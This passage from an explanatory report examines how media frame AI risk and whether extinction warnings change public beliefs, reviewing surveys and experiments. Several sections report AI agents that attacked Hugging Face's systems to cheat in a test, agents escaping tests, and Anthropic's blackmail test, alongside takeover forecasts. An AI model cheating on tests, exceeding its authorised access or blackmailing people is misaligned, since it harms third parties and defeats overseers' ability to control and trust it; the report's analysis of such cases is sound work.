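A separate group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks, including Anthropic's report on the blackmail test, and their views changed substantially. This suggests that what an article reports matters more than whether its verbs make AI sound human. However, the experiment tested calm explanatory articles in a single sitting, and their wording, such as "behave in ways", was much milder than "went rogue". Hou and colleagues accept that years of such language could still have an effect.

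### Which system, and when

The question "Can AI be controlled?" can refer to a system that exists now, a stronger one that someone may build later, or any possible system, and each version requires different evidence.

Evidence about whether existing systems can be controlled comes from tests, monitoring records and incidents. Axios wrote in September that AI companies "can no longer guarantee" that agents won't swarm and escape from their tests. The Hugging Face attack shows that one company's safeguards failed. If Marcus is right that OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the attack is weaker evidence of what a more careful company could prevent.

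Claims about whether people could control a stronger system are forecasts. Axios reported researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Geoffrey Hinton argues that people won't be able to rely on outsmarting systems more intelligent than they are. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the concern of Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, that self-improving AI could remove people from the process. *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026) raises much the same question about models that write the code for their successors. An incident today can't prove or disprove these forecasts, but it is relevant to them if it is part of a trend.

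Whether people can control every possible AI system is a theoretical question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Programmers still write programs that reliably stop, because they only need to understand the program they are writing. Similarly, a proof that nobody can guarantee control of every conceivable AI would not show that a particular system is uncontrollable. Ten years of well-behaved chatbots also would not show that people could control a superintelligence.

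Reports often move from present AI systems to future ones without saying so. The summary of *Could humans lose control of the future to AI?* (Ng, 2026), an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, begins with AI systems that have taken unauthorised actions and soon turns to whether humans could lose control of the future. The headline of *Humankind is already losing control of AI* puts the loss in the present, but the article cites Hinton's argument about future systems. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) at least makes the step explicit and attributes it to experts.

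Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier. The BBC quoted the figure without the comparison, which makes it sound like a measurement. Cotra also expected agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within six months, and thought this could later lead to a takeover. One reader of the post thought the six-month estimate was for the takeover, and another had to explain the difference.

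### A checklist for reading such a report

On 28 July 2026 Politico published a story under the headline "OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days and staged a second attack", which *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, a thread on Physics Forums, reproduces. Five questions help to make sense of it:

- Was it a test or a real event? It was both. The agents were taking a test, but the company they attacked was real. The headline conveys the attack and leaves out the test.
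- What had people set up? OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had reduced their refusals. "Rogue" hides this completely.
- Who has checked it? On that date, no outside investigator had published anything. A careful reader would have treated details about the agents' behaviour as provisional for another month.
- What was the system trying to do? "Roamed" suggests aimless wandering. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to cheat in their test.
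- Which system does it concern? It concerns particular OpenAI models under that summer's safeguards. The attack is a good reason to worry about similar agents and a weaker one to conclude that nobody could ever control a more capable system.

"OpenAI's agents hacked another company to cheat in a test" would have been shorter, and no less alarming.

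## Whether warnings in the media change beliefs

People usually rate the risk of extinction from AI higher just after reading or watching a warning about it than they did before. It is much less clear how much of that rise the warning caused, or whether any of it lasts a month. Most of the studies are small and measure beliefs within an hour of the warning, and campaigners ran several of them.

### Asking people before and after

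The weakest evidence is a pilot study by Noah Wilson, whose subjects spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Wilson reports that 52 per cent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This figure counts the people whose concern rose, so it doesn't measure what they believed afterwards.

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It ran ten surveys of 50 people. Each survey used one article or video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning, a 500-word explainer from Vox or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing the item, and there was no comparison group.

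The participants listed the three causes of human extinction they thought most likely, as in the organisation's awareness polls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. If someone added AI to the list or moved it up, the organisation counted this as a rise in awareness. Awareness rose in 26 to 64 per cent of participants, depending on the item, and in 40 per cent on average. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

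The awareness figures are weaker evidence of changed beliefs than the mean estimate. Someone who has just read that AI could cause extinction can list AI as a possible cause without having been persuaded. The scoring also treated a person who moved AI down the list the same as one who left it in place. If people's answers had changed at random, some would still have counted as more aware, with no decreases to offset them. The mean estimate doesn't have this flaw, because decreases lower it.

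In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items to compare news outlets. Awareness rose in 52 per cent of the people who saw an item from *The Economist*, but in about 30 per cent of those who saw one of two items from Fox News. More than 80 per cent of the people who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* had some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox. The organisation suggested that warnings work better when they come from a trusted source.

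Trust in the outlet could plausibly explain why some items changed beliefs more than others, but the items also differed in content. CNN's item covered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's case for pausing AI experiments, while the Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns over AI. The best reason to doubt the explanation is that two articles from *Time* had very different effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to shut AI development down raised the mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. The other article raised it by about 4, one of the smallest rises. Trust in *Time* can't explain that difference. The groups were also small. With 50 people, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

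Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models might understand human values unusually well because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with responses that the researchers could match.

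Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60 or 60–80 per cent, so the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times.

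Estimates changed most among people new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. They also became considerably more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend.

Before the talk, familiarity with the argument made no detectable difference to people's estimates. This is odd if hearing the argument raises estimates permanently, because people who had already heard it many times should then have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Perhaps the effect of earlier exposure had worn off, or people who read more about the subject also find the counterarguments. Newcomers who attend a talk with such a title may also be unusually worried to begin with. The survey can't distinguish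 between these explanations, but the first two would give less reason to expect one film to change minds permanently.

### What a rise can hide

People in a pre-post study can usually guess what the researcher is hoping for. If the researcher asks them how likely extinction is, shows them a video about it and asks again, it can seem polite to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares collected answers anonymously, which reduces this pressure, but participants could still guess what result was hoped for.

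The people in the Harvard audience had also chosen to attend. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, although the wording of the Harvard question may have encouraged higher answers. Their reactions are little guide to how people who would avoid such a warning would respond to it. Prolific's participants had less choice about what they saw, but they were paid for their attention, whereas most people can stop reading an alarming article after the headline.

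Neither team checked whether the change lasted, though the Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Longer studies have another difficulty, because other events can change people's beliefs while the study is running. In December 2022, 6.9 per cent of the organisation's participants listed AI as an extinction risk before they had seen any of its material. By April 2023 the figure was 12.3 per cent. The organisation suggested that coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase. A researcher who had shown people a video in December and questioned them again in April could easily have credited the video with a change caused by news coverage.

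A control group lets researchers separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news. Suppose they randomly assign 400 people to read either a warning about AI or an article about bees, half to each, and then ask everyone to estimate the chance of extinction from AI. They ask again a week later, after a scandal involving an AI agent has filled the news.

| | Before | One week later | Change |
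|---|---|---|---|
| Read the warning | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Read about bees | 12% | 17% | +5 points |

The people who read about bees also became more worried, because they saw the same news and because the first survey had set them thinking. The warning's own effect is the difference between the two changes:

(20 − 12) − (17 − 12) = 3 points

A pre-post study would have reported an effect of 8 points. If the researchers returned after another month and found averages of 16 and 15 per cent, the lasting effect would be one point.

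Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes only the effects that both groups share. People who read about bees won't guess that the researchers want a higher estimate of AI risk, but people who read the warning might, so the 3-point difference could still partly reflect politeness. A better comparison would be an equally serious article about AI that contains no warning. It would be better still to ask the second set of questions later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

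### Experiments with a comparison group

The effect nearly disappears when the message is very short. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group, chosen at random, then read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. These sentences express the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" frames, which other researchers had found in news coverage of AI.

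The researchers also varied the pictures. Some people saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, others saw friendly robots, and others saw Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. The rest saw no picture. Everyone then said how strongly they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

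People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read the frightening one 2.41, and those who read neither 2.50. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences was large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, and even that gap was small. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the sentences made no difference. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to those who read neither.

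The pictures had a clear effect only in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. These are the two extremes of 16 groups, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the pictures. It is still a reason for concern about illustrating AI stories with a Terminator, at least when the text is alarming too.

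Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI rather than beliefs about extinction, and a person's support may not reflect those beliefs. Someone might want more public research precisely because they accept that AI could end humanity.

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, another team of American researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 people, some of whom read a mock news article of just over 400 words. Participants rated how future AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. An article about AI's benefits made people 0.40 points more positive than a control group that had read only a definition, while an article about its risks made them 0.80 points more negative. The article about risks also slightly raised support for federal regulation and reduced trust in science. The article about benefits did not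 reduce support for regulation.

The experiment has two drawbacks for judging extinction warnings. The negative article dealt largely with problems such as surveillance, mistakes in health care and pupils who never learn to write, so it resembled coverage of everyday harms more than an extinction warning from Hinton. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule could have removed careless respondents from only the other two groups, which may have made the articles' effects look larger than they were.

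The best test of real extinction warnings comes from the experiment by Hou and colleagues, which was mainly about human-like language. They assigned 100 Americans to read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a 2023 *New York Times* story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail test. Four larger groups read neutral explainers about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy.

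People's view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale after they read the warnings. Hou and colleagues calculated that their data were about 147,000 times more likely if the warnings had some effect than if they had none. Readers also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe. Their views on who is to blame when AI causes harm and on whether AI will replace workers changed little, so the warnings had not made them more pessimistic about everything.

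Hou and colleagues looked only at changes among people who read the warnings, but their published averages also allow a comparison with the other groups. People who read the neutral explainers became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.05 to 0.13 points. Subtracting those changes raises the estimated effect of the warnings to roughly half a point, whereas the same step reduced the effect in the invented example.

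The answers about losing control of AI better illustrate why the comparison matters. Agreement that people might lose control fell by 0.14 points among those who had read the warnings, but this doesn't show that the articles reassured them, because the questions had changed. The researchers first asked about mild claims, such as that AI can influence opinions, and afterwards about stronger ones, such as that people may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Almost any group would agree less with the second set. Agreement fell further among people who had read the neutral explainers, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, so the readers of the warnings ended up more worried than they would otherwise have been.

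People who read the warnings were about 0.2 points more worried than those who read about language models, and nearly 0.6 points more worried than those who read about recommendation systems. One of the explainers on language models included the statement that nobody fully understands how they work, which may itself be a mild warning. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3 of the 100 people who read the warnings but 38 of the 200 in one of the neutral groups.

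### What nobody has tested

All of these experiments used text. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to watch a video about extinction risk, though a great many people now encounter the subject through video. The Existential Risk Observatory found that videos raised awareness more than articles, but its videos and articles had different speakers and arguments, so the format may not explain the difference.

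No one seems to have questioned people again weeks after they saw a media warning about AI extinction risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes experiments with headlines, and *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* compares emotional appeals, but both are mainly about what else people worry about or what they are willing to support.

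Large opinion surveys don't settle whether media warnings change beliefs. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' strongest concern about AI science is its unintended consequences, and that views did not improve between 2024 and 2025 as more people used AI. These findings match the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but the researchers left the question of whether coverage causes such views to later studies. People who already worry about AI may read more about its dangers.

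The missing follow-ups matter because there is a credible argument that warnings of extinction don't have a lasting effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to demand stronger AI policy, cite research in which people reminded of death become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. They expect a message as stark as the title of Soares's book to catch people's attention and then be dismissed. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

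The experiments count against the strongest version of this argument, since neither the readers in Hou and colleagues' study nor the newcomers at Harvard dismissed the warnings. But an hour-long study would not detect a defence that takes a few days to develop.

### What earlier disaster films did

There doesn't seem to be any published study of how *The AI Doc* affected its viewers. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a campus screening where the mathematician Daniel Rockmore led a discussion with four other academics. Surveying the audience afterwards would have been easy, but the results would have reflected the discussion as well as the film.

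The most useful precedent is *The Day After*, the film that Tristan Harris hopes to emulate. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*). Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned them again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. They felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities.

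Many of these changes appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the public controversy around it had contributed to its impact. A film may therefore influence people who never see it, which makes its effect very hard to measure. Comparing viewers with non-viewers will show little if both groups have spent the same week arguing about nuclear war. That could be why a thesis, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effect of watching. It did find that people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to tune in, so viewers already differed from non-viewers before the film aired.

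If everyone's beliefs changed, though, the film may not have been the cause. American nuclear missiles began arriving in West Germany that week, and surveys taken before and after the broadcast can't separate the film's effect from the effect of the missiles.

The public's broad outlook on nuclear war seems to have been stable, whatever effect the film had in November 1983. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most beliefs had changed remarkably little in four decades. People in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Most Americans expected to die if one happened, but they seldom worried about it. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who knew the odds and went on with her normal life. The AI studies mostly measure people's probability estimates,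 and Fiske's review suggests that someone can hold a very high estimate without giving the subject much thought.

A disaster film can make the disaster seem less likely. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current, causing extreme weather worldwide and then a new ice age. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports that the film caused a media storm before it opened. Researchers who studied its German audience found that after seeing it, people thought climate change was less probable but were more willing to act or to call for political action. Perhaps the film had tied a gradual process to events that viewers couldn't believe in. Films that show a superintelligence wiping out humanity in an afternoon could have the same problem, especially with viewers who hadn't previously thought of AI risk as science fiction.

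Researchers gave questionnaires to 300 people at screenings of the same film in Norwich, England, and invited some of them to discussion groups a month later. This follow-up was modest, but more extensive than in any of the studies of AI warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue, citing research, that *An Inconvenient Truth* made climate change more prominent and mobilised people, but they don't say by how much. Al Gore's film presumably attracted many people who already agreed with him. Big Think describes the same pattern for Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* and for *The Passion of the Christ*, whose audience was already strongly religious and left with stronger faith. Such films reinforce beliefs more than they change them. People who bought tickets for *The AI Doc* may also have agreed with it already, but those who came across it on Prime Video probably had more varied views.

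These precedents apply only partly to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that viewers of *The Day After* had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions of people then alive had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The film made a familiar danger vivid, whereas a film about AI has to explain the danger first, to an audience that can't remember anything like it. But people have more room to change their minds about an unfamiliar subject, as the newcomers at Harvard did.

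*The AI Doc* also gives its audience both messages, with Yudkowsky predicting extinction and Peter Diamandis promising abundance, whereas Gore's film and *The Day After* each presented one danger. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sentences ended up with about the same views as they would have had after reading neither. If a two-hour film works like two sentences, which is a big assumption, many viewers of *The AI Doc* may have left the cinema with much the same opinion of AI as before.

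Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the film changes beliefs. They could recruit 1,000 people who haven't seen it and pay a random half to watch it at home within a week and the rest to watch it two months later. They could question everyone at the start, the day after the first group watches, and just before the second group does. The second group would serve as the control, and the last round would show how much of the effect had lasted.

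## Whether warnings crowd out present harms or lead people to act

Critics such as Emily Bender expect warnings about extinction to draw concern away from AI's present harms, and Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the constant focus on doomsday had made matters worse. People who issue these warnings hope that fear will lead the public to make demands of their governments. Both sides would be wrong if people kept worrying about present harms but did nothing about extinction, which might happen.

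### Extinction headlines and other worries

The main test of the distraction hypothesis is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published in April 2025. They registered their predictions in advance and ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

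Each time, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

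People then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, and in June they asked all three questions.

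The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
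| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values to account for false positives among their 69 predictions.

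Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It fits the distraction hypothesis, since a biased hiring program may well seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The June experiment didn't reproduce the fall, and it was the better test because it had more people and each rated every statement instead of just one. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around the rise of 0.11, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

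In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support this for likelihood, but people rated the impact of catastrophic risks and present harms about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd if people took the question literally, since few things could matter more than everyone dying. Perhaps some gave catastrophe a lower impact score because they found it hard to believe.

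### Attention may run out before worry does

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments tested only part of the claim. The researchers asked respondents to rate present harms, so respondents couldn't overlook them. Without that prompt, someone who has spent an evening reading about extinction may not think about facial recognition at all.

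Climate change researchers have tested whether concern about one threat crowds out concern about others. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others, and the "finite pool of attention" hypothesis makes the same claim about attention. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test of both, drawing on surveys, news and Twitter posts from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and likewise found little sign that concern about the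 climate had fallen.

If AI follows this pattern, a month of extinction stories could leave people just as worried about discrimination when asked, but less likely to read about it or bring it up themselves. The parallel is imperfect because COVID and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and discrimination are both AI issues, so a story about one may remind people of the other. Fear of losing work to technology, at least, has grown alongside the warnings. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

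### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Many critics who call the warnings a distraction are thinking of institutions rather than individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

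*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, by a group of mostly philosophers, breaks down the institutional argument that talk of existential risk draws effort away from present harms. According to this argument, such talk does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems. The paper examines whether each effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

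Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but according to the paper, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone concerned with discrimination might prioritize removing biased material from training data, which might look useless to someone concerned with extinction.

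One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The veto is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because a failed bill still takes up legislators' time.

Existential risk appeared in only about 7 per cent of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024, so it can't have displaced a large share of the coverage of other harms. Nobody seems to have tested whether a newspaper that runs more stories about extinction then runs fewer about discrimination.

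The evidence on funders is limited, but it doesn't suggest that funding for work on present harms disappeared. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But these donors already cared about the subject, so their grants are weak evidence of what a new donor would choose.

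The clearest case of warnings displacing attention to present harms is the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued in defence that countries could handle problems such as bias through their own laws and existing international bodies. That is a reasonable division of labour, provided countries do address those problems.

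American state legislatures have mostly passed AI laws on present harms, which is evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction crowd those harms out of legislation. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state laws on AI by 1 July, along with 28 on data centres. Fourteen of the AI laws regulate companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Only Illinois passed a new safety law for the most advanced models, as California and New York had in 2025.

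Algorithmic discrimination, one of the present harms that Bender and Hanna care about most, did lose ground. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protections against it. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a much weaker one before the original had taken effect. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, attributes this to sustained legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Justice Department joined. President Trump had also ordered officials in December 2025 to challenge burdensome state AI laws, while sparing those on child safety and data centres. This pressure explains the retreat better than talk of extinction does. Chatbots and data centres are present concerns too, so if anything displaced discrimination from the agenda, it was probably other present harms.

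### The case against campaigning on extinction

Warnings about extinction may do little damage to other causes, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings do very little good. They take extinction risk seriously, but think campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead. They argue partly from psychological tendencies, such as people becoming defensive when reminded of death, but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

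In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, even though around 60 per cent of people say in polls that they are concerned about losing control of AI.

Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement but were rare even then, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because few worried people would type the exact words "AI extinction". They might search for "will AI kill us" or the name of someone they had just seen on television.

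The strongest evidence is a test of 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

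Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because people had to choose between messages, the test measured only which ones they preferred. A message about extinction could lose to one about jobs every time and still persuade people who saw it alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could noticeably lower its average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence could have done the same to the extinction theme. People are also often wrong about what would make them act.

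Other research supports the preference for concrete stories. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable person raised it more than stories about statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. Campaigners warning of extinction have no victims to interview, which makes their work harder but not hopeless.

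### Fear, hope and support for policy

A warning's tone may matter as much as its subject. A student ran a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. A control group read no article about AI risk. Three other groups each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

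The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which may have limited its effect. This lower credibility gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues' fear that people will dismiss stark warnings, but on balance the article still made people more worried.

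Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Compared with the control group, all three groups of readers were more supportive of a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. People who felt more afraid tended to want regulation more. The hopeful article was less frightening, but it seems to have made up for this by persuading readers that regulation could work.

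The fearful article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less inclined to support one. This makes sense because someone frightened enough may want AI development to stop, whether or not they trust a regulator. Campaigners for a pause may therefore need a different message from campaigners for a new agency.

The student called the work highly imperfect because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the results. The explanations based on emotion are weaker than the comparisons between articles, because the experiment randomly assigned articles but not emotions. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles said they were slightly more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk or talk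 about it in the next six months, but the experiment didn't check whether they did.

### Agreement, priority and action

A person can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but vote based on food prices and never write to a politician about either. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, while treating an issue as a priority means putting it ahead of others, and acting on it takes time or money.

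*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in October 2026. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers a poll from the week after Dario Amodei called for slower development. Yet even after weeks of extinction warnings, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top issues before the midterm elections.

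The protests were small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people demonstrated outside a technology conference on 17 September, five days after Amodei's call. A rally on 21 November by PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on advanced systems, drew around 1,000 people, and hundreds marched through London on 5 December, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Different groups organised the events, so the numbers can't show whether the movement is growing. The London marchers also wanted to halt data centre expansion, so it is unclear how many came because they were worried about extinction.

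So far this is what Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted. But some campaigns in 2026 combined extinction warnings with everyday concerns. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call for Americans to walk out on 20 October, quotes Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone. Its partners include a nurses' union, climate groups and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. The call isn't evidence that many people took part, but the list of partners shows that organisations with very different concerns were willing to campaign alongside an extinction warning.

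The warnings may also have influenced policy without a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues expected governments to favour faster development unless the public pushed back. Yet by the end of September, within weeks of the warnings from inside the companies, President Trump and the companies had signed their safety agreement. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to this and how much the summer's hacking incidents did. The agreement was voluntary, which fits the view that politicians adopt few binding measures when voters have other priorities.

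Everyday harms from AI have led to far more binding law than extinction risk has, but those laws may do little to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that outrage over suicides linked to chatbots would lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help against catastrophic risks. They also worried that politicians would stop at superficial measures. Most of the chatbot laws of 2026 require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to deal with dangers such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. These rules help protect lonely teenagers, but they would do little to contain an AI agent that had broken into another company's servers.

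Oregon's law goes further by letting individuals sue, and a bill still before California's legislature in July would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it. But the law that requires independent audits of the most advanced models is Illinois's, which legislators aimed at catastrophic risks from the start. The audits begin in 2028, according to Engine.

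## Public opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026

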